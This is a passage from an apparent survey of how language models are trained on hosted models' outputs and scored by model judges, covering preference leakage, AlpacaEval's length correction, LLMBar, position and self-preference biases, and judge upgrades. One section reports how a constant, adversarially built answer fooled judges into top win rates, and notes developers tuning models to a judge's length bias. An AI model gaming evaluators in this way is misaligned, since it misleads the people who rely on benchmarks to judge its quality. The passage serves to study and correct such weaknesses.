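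With more imitation data, the crowdworkers' ratings stayed roughly flat and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Starting from a larger model improved both. The group concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. Self-Instruct is consistent with this, since it improved GPT-3 without any outside source of knowledge.

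The study's case against imitation is narrower than its title suggests. The group started from models with at most 13 billion weights and used only supervised fine-tuning. Training on its narrow dataset worked fairly well, and the imitation models also became less likely to produce toxic replies, as ChatGPT is. The result still weakens any claim that an imitation model matches the original in general if the evidence is people's preferences between answers.

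### The teacher and the critic

Gudibande and colleagues left open whether training on a hosted model's preferences could improve another model more than training on its answers. By 2024 a popular method trained a model first on ShareGPT answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and then on preferences supplied by GPT-4. The second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), usually produced a clear improvement, which researchers credited to learning from preferences.

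Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the second stage also brought in a stronger model. They call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that supplies preferences the critic. If GPT-3.5 is the teacher and GPT-4 is the critic, the improvement could come from using preferences or simply from access to GPT-4.

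To separate the two, they gave every method the same instructions, drawn from about 46,000 in ShareGPT. In the RLAIF runs, a model first learned from the teacher's answers to 10% of the instructions, then was trained with DPO on the critic's preferences for the other 90%. In the comparison runs, the model only imitated a teacher's answers to all of the instructions. They started from several open-weight models and measured win rates against Davinci003, with the critic as judge.

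After a model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, further training on preferences from GPT-4 or Claude could raise its win rate by more than ten points, though LLaMA 7B gained much less from GPT-4's preferences. For every starting model, imitating GPT-4's answers alone worked at least as well as imitating GPT-3.5's and then training on GPT-4's preferences. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. A smaller experiment using Claude for both gave the same result.

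Sharma and colleagues suggest that a weak model never produces the good answers that preferences could reinforce. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions. A teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and a student's on the 40th. One learner imitates the teacher. The other receives correct preferences between pairs of the student's own actions, fits a reward $\hat{r}$ to them, and chooses action $a$ with probability

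$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\, e^{\hat{r}(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_s$ is the student's original distribution and $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student takes an ordinary action 1% of the time and an excellent one once in a million. If the excellent action's reward is 0.5 higher, the exponential multiplies its relative chance by $e^5 \approx 148$, and the learner still takes it only about 1.5% as often as the ordinary one. The reward estimate will also be poor for an action that almost never appears in the labelled pairs. In the toy problem, the imitator ended up with the higher average reward.

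This explanation only partly fits the main experiment, where each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the data included a strong answer to every instruction, but the preference stage still added almost nothing. A simpler reason may be that a critic will nearly always prefer GPT-4's answer to a small model's. The label then adds little information beyond which model wrote which answer, and the imitator already has GPT-4's answer to copy.

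The group's other explanation is that some starting models respond poorly to preferences. They swapped the preference data of LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, another open-weight model of the same size. LLaMA won 45.0% of comparisons after training on its own data and 47.6% after training on Mistral's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with LLaMA's. The swap changed each model's result by 2.6 points, while the two models differed by more than 20 points.

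Sharma and colleagues do not extend the finding to human feedback. People who write demonstrations in bulk may write hasty ones yet still recognise a better answer, so they can convey more by choosing between answers than by writing them. A hosted model, by contrast, writes a full answer cheaply, and having it compare two long answers may even cost more.

### Preference leakage

Another problem is preference leakage, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define in *Preference Leakage* as an inflated score that a judge gives a student model because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The judge and the model that generated the data may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do. Preference leakage differs from a judge's preference for its own answers because the judge is scoring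 the student's answers.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight LLaMA 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 instructions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions with no instruction training, so that the copies had not already learned from another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA then each judged the fine-tuned models against one another on two public sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

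Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $a_i$ be the average of $w_{ii}$ and $w_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - a_j}{a_j}\right).$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, each judge gave its own student the higher win rate. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student only 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student, with 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, gives 16.9%. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 here.

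Averaged over both sets of questions, the scores vary widely from pair to pair.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
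| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is thus common but not universal, and the three largest scores all involve Gemini. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased. The group had three people label 100 questions to find out. Compared with their choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This order is only suggestive because the sample was so small.

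Li and colleagues tested how stable the leakage effect is. It also appeared in Chinese, where the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% for comparable students in English. When they reworded the judging prompts, the large effects remained but changed in size, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. The evidence that leakage occurs between these models is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular score.

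The leakage score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data. It was 23.6% when the same model did both, 8.9% when the judges were close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% when they were older models from the same families. Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no safe threshold.

The score also depended heavily on what the student learned from. Students that imitated answers scored 23.6%, while those that learned from the same models' preferences through DPO scored 5.2%. Imitation passes on the hosted model's phrasing and layout, whereas a preference only selects between existing answers. On this evidence, training on preferences from the same annotators that judge the results, as AlpacaFarm did, carries less risk than training on a judge's answers.

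The judges did not seem to recognise their students. They identified them about as well as guessing or worse, although a small trained classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time. Surface features explain part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Google had by then withdrawn Gemini 1.5, which produced the original result, so the group had to run this test with Gemini 2.0 as the judge.

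Adding a warning against favouritism to the judge's prompt didn't help. On pairs with human labels, a measure of GPT-4's bias was 17.8 without the warning and 18.3 with it. A correction fitted to separate examples reduced the bias to 7.3. Using an unrelated judge is simpler, but many developers don't disclose their training data, so researchers often can't be sure that a judge is unrelated.

Leakage also complicates the teacher and critic result. Sharma and colleagues used the critic as judge to give preferences the best possible chance. But when GPT-4 wrote the answers, it also judged the models that had imitated them, and Li and colleagues found the most leakage in this arrangement. Some of the advantage of imitating GPT-4 over the mixed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recipe may be a bias in the judge. The runs with Claude have the same problem, because Claude judged its own imitators. The finding that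 GPT-4's preferences added little to GPT-4's answers is less exposed to this bias, since both models compared had learned from GPT-4's text.

### Contract terms on training with outputs

OpenAI's contracts restrict this kind of training. Its services agreement for business and API customers forbids them to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". Its terms for individual users contain a similar ban and also prohibit extracting output automatically, so a researcher may not collect a dataset by running a script on the ChatGPT website.

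An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), explicitly allowed customers to use output for models primarily intended to categorise, classify or organise data. A model that sorts emails by topic would fit that description. A reward model is harder to place because it scores answers much as a classifier does, but is usually used to train another model to write better ones.

The ban applies to all output, so a file of preferences seems to be as restricted as a file of answers. It is less clear whether a university's small instruction-following model competes with OpenAI, and researchers have responded by limiting what they release or reuse. Taori and colleagues cited the restriction as one reason to allow only academic use of Alpaca. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, said that their datasets were for scientific evaluation only and that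 the institute uses no OpenAI or Anthropic data internally. A company that wants to build on such a study may therefore need to replace the training data, and the published result doesn't show how well the method works with another model's answers.

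## Scoring models with a hosted judge: AlpacaEval

One of the two question sets in the preference leakage study comes from AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard for instruction-following models. The group behind AlpacaFarm released it in 2023, and a hosted OpenAI model judges every comparison. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, scoring a model costs less than $10 in API fees and takes under three minutes, so developers can run it many times during training. The documentation advises against using the score for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

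### How an answer becomes a win rate

AlpacaEval uses the 805 instructions in AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, with small format changes. Each instruction has a stored reference answer. In the first version, Davinci003 wrote the reference answers and GPT-4 was the judge. Version 2, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo for both.

The model under test answers every instruction. For each instruction, the software puts the two answers in random order, labels them "m" and "M", and prompts the judge to reply with only the label of the answer that is better from a human perspective. The software saves each verdict and reuses it when scoring the same pair again, so it sends no new request.

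Version 1 recorded each verdict as a win or a loss. Version 2 instead requests the log probabilities of the two labels. If $\ell_t$ is the log probability of the tested model's label and $\ell_r$ that of the reference's, the tested model receives

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{e^{\ell_t} + e^{\ell_r}},$$

and its win rate is the average of $p$ over the 805 instructions. Suppose the judge gives the tested model's label a probability of 0.55 on the question about stress, and the reference's label 0.45. Version 1 would have counted a full win, while version 2 counts 0.55 of one. A close call therefore has little effect on the score in either direction. The method needs a judge that returns log probabilities, which rules out GPT-6 Astra.

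The official leaderboard has had no updates since 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Klu. AlpacaEval's software still works, and researchers have since studied the same kind of judge with much newer models.

### Checks against human choices

To validate the first version, the group collected four crowdworkers' choices on each of about 650 pairs and calculated agreement and variability as in AlpacaFarm. The table also gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of nine models and the human ranking.

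| Judge | Agreement with people | Variability | Rank correlation | Cost per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 14.6% | 0.97 | $13.60 |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 34.3% | 1.00 (by definition) | $300 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 62.2% | 0% | 0.27 | $0 |

These figures are the main argument for model judges. GPT-4 predicted the human majority better than a single crowdworker did, for less than a twentieth of the price, mainly because its verdicts were more consistent. The majority of four GPT-4 verdicts, which removes most of the random variation, still differed from the human majority on 28% of pairs.

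The length rule in the last row agrees with the human labels nearly as often as a crowdworker does, but it ranks models badly, so agreement alone is a poor measure of a judge's quality. The group also reports that the crowdworkers often favoured style over factual accuracy, which is a weakness in the human labels.

The main check on version 2 is a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a website where users type an instruction, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Arena has far more voters and fresher instructions than AlpacaFarm had, although its voters may also reward surface features.

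### Length bias and the regression that corrects it

When two answers differed noticeably in length, the version 1 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time. The group at first did not correct for this because its crowdworkers had much the same preference. But once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models' answers longer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much verbosity changes the win rate by adding one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, asking for either as much detail as possible or a concise answer. GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers are the reference, so its baseline win rate is 50% by definition. The request for detail raised its win rate to 64.3%, and the request for brevity lowered it to 22.9%.

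To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For tested model $m$, reference model $b$ and instruction $x$, the regression predicts that the judge will choose the tested model's answer with probability

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

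The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the reference answer, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models. Because $\tanh$ flattens out at 1, each additional paragraph has less effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference model, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

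The length-controlled win rate keeps the fitted coefficients, sets $\Delta$ to zero on every instruction and averages the predictions:

$$W_{LC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

In an example with invented coefficients for the question about stress, the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0.1 and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8. The tested model's numbered list is 900 characters longer than the reference answer, and $s$ is 600. The length term is then $0.8 \times \tanh(1.5) \approx 0.72$, the sum is 0.32, and the predicted chance of a win is 58%. With $\Delta = 0$ the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the list was the favourite only because of its length. Doubling the extra length to 1,800 characters would have raised the length term only to 0.80.

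Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates how often the judge would choose this model if its answers were as long as the reference answers, without shortening any answers or running new comparisons with the judge. The estimate depends on the regression separating the effect of length from that of quality. If a model writes more on the instructions where its answers are better, $\phi_{m,b}$ will include some of the effect of quality, and the correction will remove it.

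| Model tested | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Range in points | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |

The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range by more than three quarters. The other two models' ranges fall by only two or three points, but their corrected scores are higher, so the ranges also shrink relative to the scores. Some of the remaining range may be legitimate, since a model told to be concise may leave out useful content. But asking for detail still raises the score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the target length changed.

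The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged about half the reference's length, rose 20 places on the leaderboard under the new scores. Several open-weight models with long answers fell eight places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them to AlpacaEval's judge.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of that increase gave a $p$-value of 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive. The wide spread of models also raised the correlation, as it did in AlpacaFarm. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, calculated the correlation for 20 top models only and got 0.91. The older benchmark MT-Bench also had a correlation of 0.91, and LMSYS's own new benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, had 0.94.

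Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the strong ones at normal length. The regression then attributed the losses to the short answers' length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which reduced the inflated figure to 12.2% and hardly affected unmanipulated entries.

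### A constant answer with a winning score

A judge may reward length, and it can also be fooled deliberately. To test how far, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "model" that returned the same text for every instruction. It earned a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best model that the maintainers had verified. It also matched or beat the best verified scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench.

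The researchers built the constant answer without using the benchmark's instructions, so keeping those instructions secret would not have stopped them. Length control did not help either. The answer was short, and its length-controlled score was almost ten points higher than its raw score.

Scores for ordinary entries can still be useful despite this result. Constant answers that merely sounded persuasive won less than 1% of comparisons, and an honest developer is unlikely to stumble on a text that works. But the result limits what the correlation with Chatbot Arena can establish, because that correlation comes from models that were answering the instructions and may not hold for an entry optimised against the judge. AlpacaEval publishes the answers of the models on its leaderboard, and anyone who reads a handful of them can spot a constant answer. Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that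 a cheater could make the manipulation much harder to notice. AlpacaEval's maintainers rerun only models that reach the top five.

### LLMBar: following the instruction or looking good

Crowdworkers choose answers partly by taste, so a judge's agreement with them can't show whether it checks that an answer follows the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar to test for this separately, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of its 419 pairs contains one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. Two of the researchers who had not written the pairs labelled a sample of 80 and agreed on 94%, compared with 66% in AlpacaFarm.

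The researchers took a hundred natural pairs from existing datasets, then filtered and edited them until one answer in each pair was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial. In the largest adversarial group, the correct answer is a weak model's response to the real instruction, and the wrong answer is a person's or stronger model's response to a similar but different instruction. If the user asks for common causes of stress, the wrong answer might be a polished guide to relieving it. The researchers then discarded candidates that ChatGPT usually judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

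| GPT-4 as judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | Same choice after swapping (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| With explicit rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules, both orders, then a reasoned decision | 94.0% | 80.3% | 96.8% |
| Rules, own criteria and own answer as a guide | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

The rules told the judge, among other things, to put honest execution of the instruction first. This simple change removed more than a quarter of the errors on adversarial pairs. Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing made it less accurate, because the reasoning often focused on the wrong answer's superficial appeal. Showing the pair in both orders (third row) made GPT-4 more consistent but no more accurate.

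Weaker judges hardly beat guessing on the adversarial pairs. ChatGPT did poorly partly because the researchers had selected pairs that it got wrong. AlpacaFarm's reward models did worse. The one trained on human labels chose correctly on 38% of adversarial pairs, and the one trained on simulated labels on 31%. A model optimised against either would learn to look helpful at the expense of following instructions.

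Small judges still do poorly on the test. *VERA* (2026), which updates a judge repeatedly during training, raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 65% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 70% for one with 14 billion, a little below GPT-4's accuracy with the plain prompt in 2023.

### Position bias

A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, which keeps this bias from favouring either model, but the bias still pulls every score towards 50%, as AlpacaFarm's random label flips do. For example, if a judge decides 20% of pairs by position alone and the tested model wins 60% of the rest, random order gives the model half of the pairs decided by position, so its win rate is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 58\%$.

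The size and even the direction of a judge's position bias depend on the task, so a researcher can't use one published estimate to correct for it everywhere. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 83% of the same model's order-dependent verdicts went to the second answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias was more extreme on those summaries, with 794 of its 908 order-dependent verdicts going to the second answer in both orders and only one going to the first in both.

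The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the cost, but it also helps identify unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they chose the same answer both times. On the pairs where they changed their choice, their first verdict was right only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

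Scoring answers against a list of criteria has the same problem, because the criteria also come in an order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Self-preference

Researchers also worry that a judge will overrate its own answers. Dubois and colleagues compared length-controlled win rates from three judges, always with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference.

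| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

As a judge, Claude scored itself about 3 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, and scored every other model in the table lower. Mistral scored every model higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, with the largest increase, about 13 points, for itself. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral scored GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference is real but often smaller than the differences between models. That holds for models as far apart as these, but Claude's lead over Mistral was 15 points with Claude as judge and 2 points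 with Mistral as judge, so the choice of judge could easily determine which of two similar models ranks higher.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers. *UDA* (2025) measures each judge against other judges on the Arena-Hard questions and finds biases from −38% to +90%, where the negative values mean that some models underrate themselves.

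*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical questions and found that all of them favoured their own answers. The clearest case was a Qwen model. Its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but it still ranked them higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, so replacing a judge with one of those models doesn't remove the bias. Judges also favour models trained on their answers, a problem called preference leakage.

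### Consistent and wrong

Most of these measurements cover only a few judges each, many of them old. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 verdicts at temperature 0 on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

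A judge can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if it returns the same verdict when someone repeats the question, and valid if that verdict is right. A judge that always picks the first answer will agree with itself perfectly across ten runs, but its verdicts will have nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

Two real judges came close to this. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. But Norman and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 points away from half and Gemini's was 12.5, while Claude Opus 4.6's was only 0.4.

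Swapping the order catches that fault, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would still pass both the repetition test and the swap test. Only pairs with a known right answer, such as LLMBar's, can expose this bias.

Harder questions made most judges less stable. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

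A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. The MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences move a judge several places, but Llama's fall reflects a real weakness. It chose the correct answer in only 66% of JudgeBench's pairs, compared with about 96% for the best judges. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at spotting mistakes.

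Norman and colleagues ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. AlpacaEval's first judge agreed with people on 69.2% of pairs. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.38. For one crowdworker it is 0.31.

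On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% agreement corresponded to a $\kappa$ of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but chance can't account for all of this one. If people chose the first answer, the second and a tie about equally often, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, and the $\kappa$ probably includes them, so part of the gap may come from how judges handle ties.

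Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 new judges, so length bias may have shrunk a great deal since 2023. However, they tested only one prompt and switched off reasoning in the models that normally reason before they answer. A plain correlation also doesn't hold quality constant, which AlpacaEval's regression is designed to do.

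*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated comparisons with two judges pinned to fixed versions at temperature 0, and individual verdicts still changed between runs. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs, though one of the two models was clearly stronger. AlpacaEval saves its verdicts, so a second run returns the first run's choices and hides this variation. Norman and colleagues turned off such saving, but they made all their measurements within five weeks in March and April 2026, so their results describe the judges that the endpoints served at that time.

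## What happens when the judge is replaced

Replacing the judge can change a model's win rate even if every answer stays the same. Researchers who study toxic language ran into this problem early, with a simpler kind of hosted scorer.

### The Perspective API

The Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It scores how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. The API is a classifier and doesn't follow instructions, but studies use it the way they use a judge. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers that used or examined it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

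Jigsaw updated the scorer over the years, sometimes without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts, starting with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to see whether a model will continue them offensively. Under the original scores, from 2020 or earlier, 21,744 of these prompts were toxic, but under the February 2023 scores only 11,676 were. Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. For example, the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer scorer was better on such texts, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

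Replacing the judge matters for HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that scored each model when it joined and then kept the score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of its 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months. One metric, the share of outputs classed as toxic, changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but fell three places because other models overtook it.

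Individual papers had the same problem. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, copied its competitors' scores from an earlier publication. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs only months after the paper was published. UDDIA's main toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the method looked worse against its competitors than it had before.

One recommendation is that a benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model joins. If the control scores have moved, the benchmark should rescore every model. This will be impossible with Perspective after 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with migration. Anyone who wants to link old toxicity scores to a new scorer will need to run Perspective and the new scorer on the same texts by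 that date.

### One model, two win rates

The same thing can happen to a win rate. Let $w$ be the true win rate, as people would judge it. Suppose that the judge recognises real wins at a rate $s$ and real losses at a rate $q$. It then reports

$$W_{\text{obs}} = ws + (1-w)(1-q),$$

which adds the wins it recognises to the losses it mistakes for wins.

Suppose a hypothetical model has $w = 0.5$. A judge with $s = q = 0.8$ gives it $0.40 + 0.10 = 50\%$. Replacing that judge with one that has $s = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$ raises the result to $0.45 + 0.15 = 60\%$, although the model has not changed. Both judges are right on 80% of the pairs, so comparing their accuracy would show no difference.

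A second, better model with $w = 0.6$ scores 56% under the old judge and 66% under the new one, so either judge alone ranks the two models correctly. But if the leaderboard scored the better model before the switch and the weaker one after it, the weaker model leads 60% to 56%.

### What changes in an upgrade

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of upgrading a judge. It tests the move to a larger model in the same series with open-weight Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the move to a newer release with four versions of MiniMax's hosted M2 model. All eight models judged the pairs in LLMBar, along with 894 pairs from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena. They also graded 200 answers to technical questions.

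The researchers compared each judge with the next by counting the pairs that only one of the two got right. After correcting for 18 such tests, they found a reliable gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on both LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

The MiniMax releases are not necessarily interchangeable, because they could be equally accurate and still give a model different win rates, like the two invented judges above. Yang and colleagues did not report those win rates.

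They also found a different best judge on each of the three sets of pairs. Norman and colleagues' rankings also changed with the benchmark, so a replacement judge needs to be checked on the task it will be used for, whatever its general reputation.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how replacing the judge affects individual items. They had open-weight judges score 348 machine-learning research proposals, based on conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. Each comparison was between two successive versions from one family and kept the proposals, the prompt and each version's exact weights fixed. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, a reference set that included clearly sound and clearly flawed ones, and used the other 300 as the pool.

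The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations (SD). "Separation" is the difference between a judge's average scores for the sound and flawed anchors.

| Upgrade | Average score in the pool | Separation | Top 30% replaced | Part due to the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (may be chance) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% | 35 points |
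| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% | 14 points |

The last column is needed because some proposals enter or leave the top 30% by chance even when the same version of a judge scores the pool twice. The old Mistral judge was especially inconsistent, so the upgrade itself accounts for only 14 points of the 59%. Gemma's average score hardly changed, but its upgrade changed the selection the most.

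Mistral-Small 3.2 had a more basic fault. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor did. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The scores did not collapse on a set of code reviews, so a researcher who had tested the new judge only on code would not have seen the problem.

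Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item $x$ as

$$\text{score}(x) = g\big(a \cdot z(x) + b\big),$$

where $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, $a$ is the importance it gives to each, $b$ is its general leniency, and $g$ is an increasing function that turns the total into a mark. If an upgrade changes only $b$, the order of the items survives and a simple conversion from old scores to new ones works. A change in $a$ reorders the items. Two proposals with equal old scores can then receive different new ones, so no conversion table can be right and the researcher has to rescore everything. If $g$ becomes nearly flat, as with Mistral, there is nothing to convert, and Zhang and Yang advise against using the judge for that task.

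Real upgrades mix these changes. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, so the two shifts nearly cancel in the average. Qwen's shift was more even, but the best straight-line conversion still explained less than 8% of the variation in individual proposals' score changes. All three upgrades reordered the proposals more than a repeat run did.

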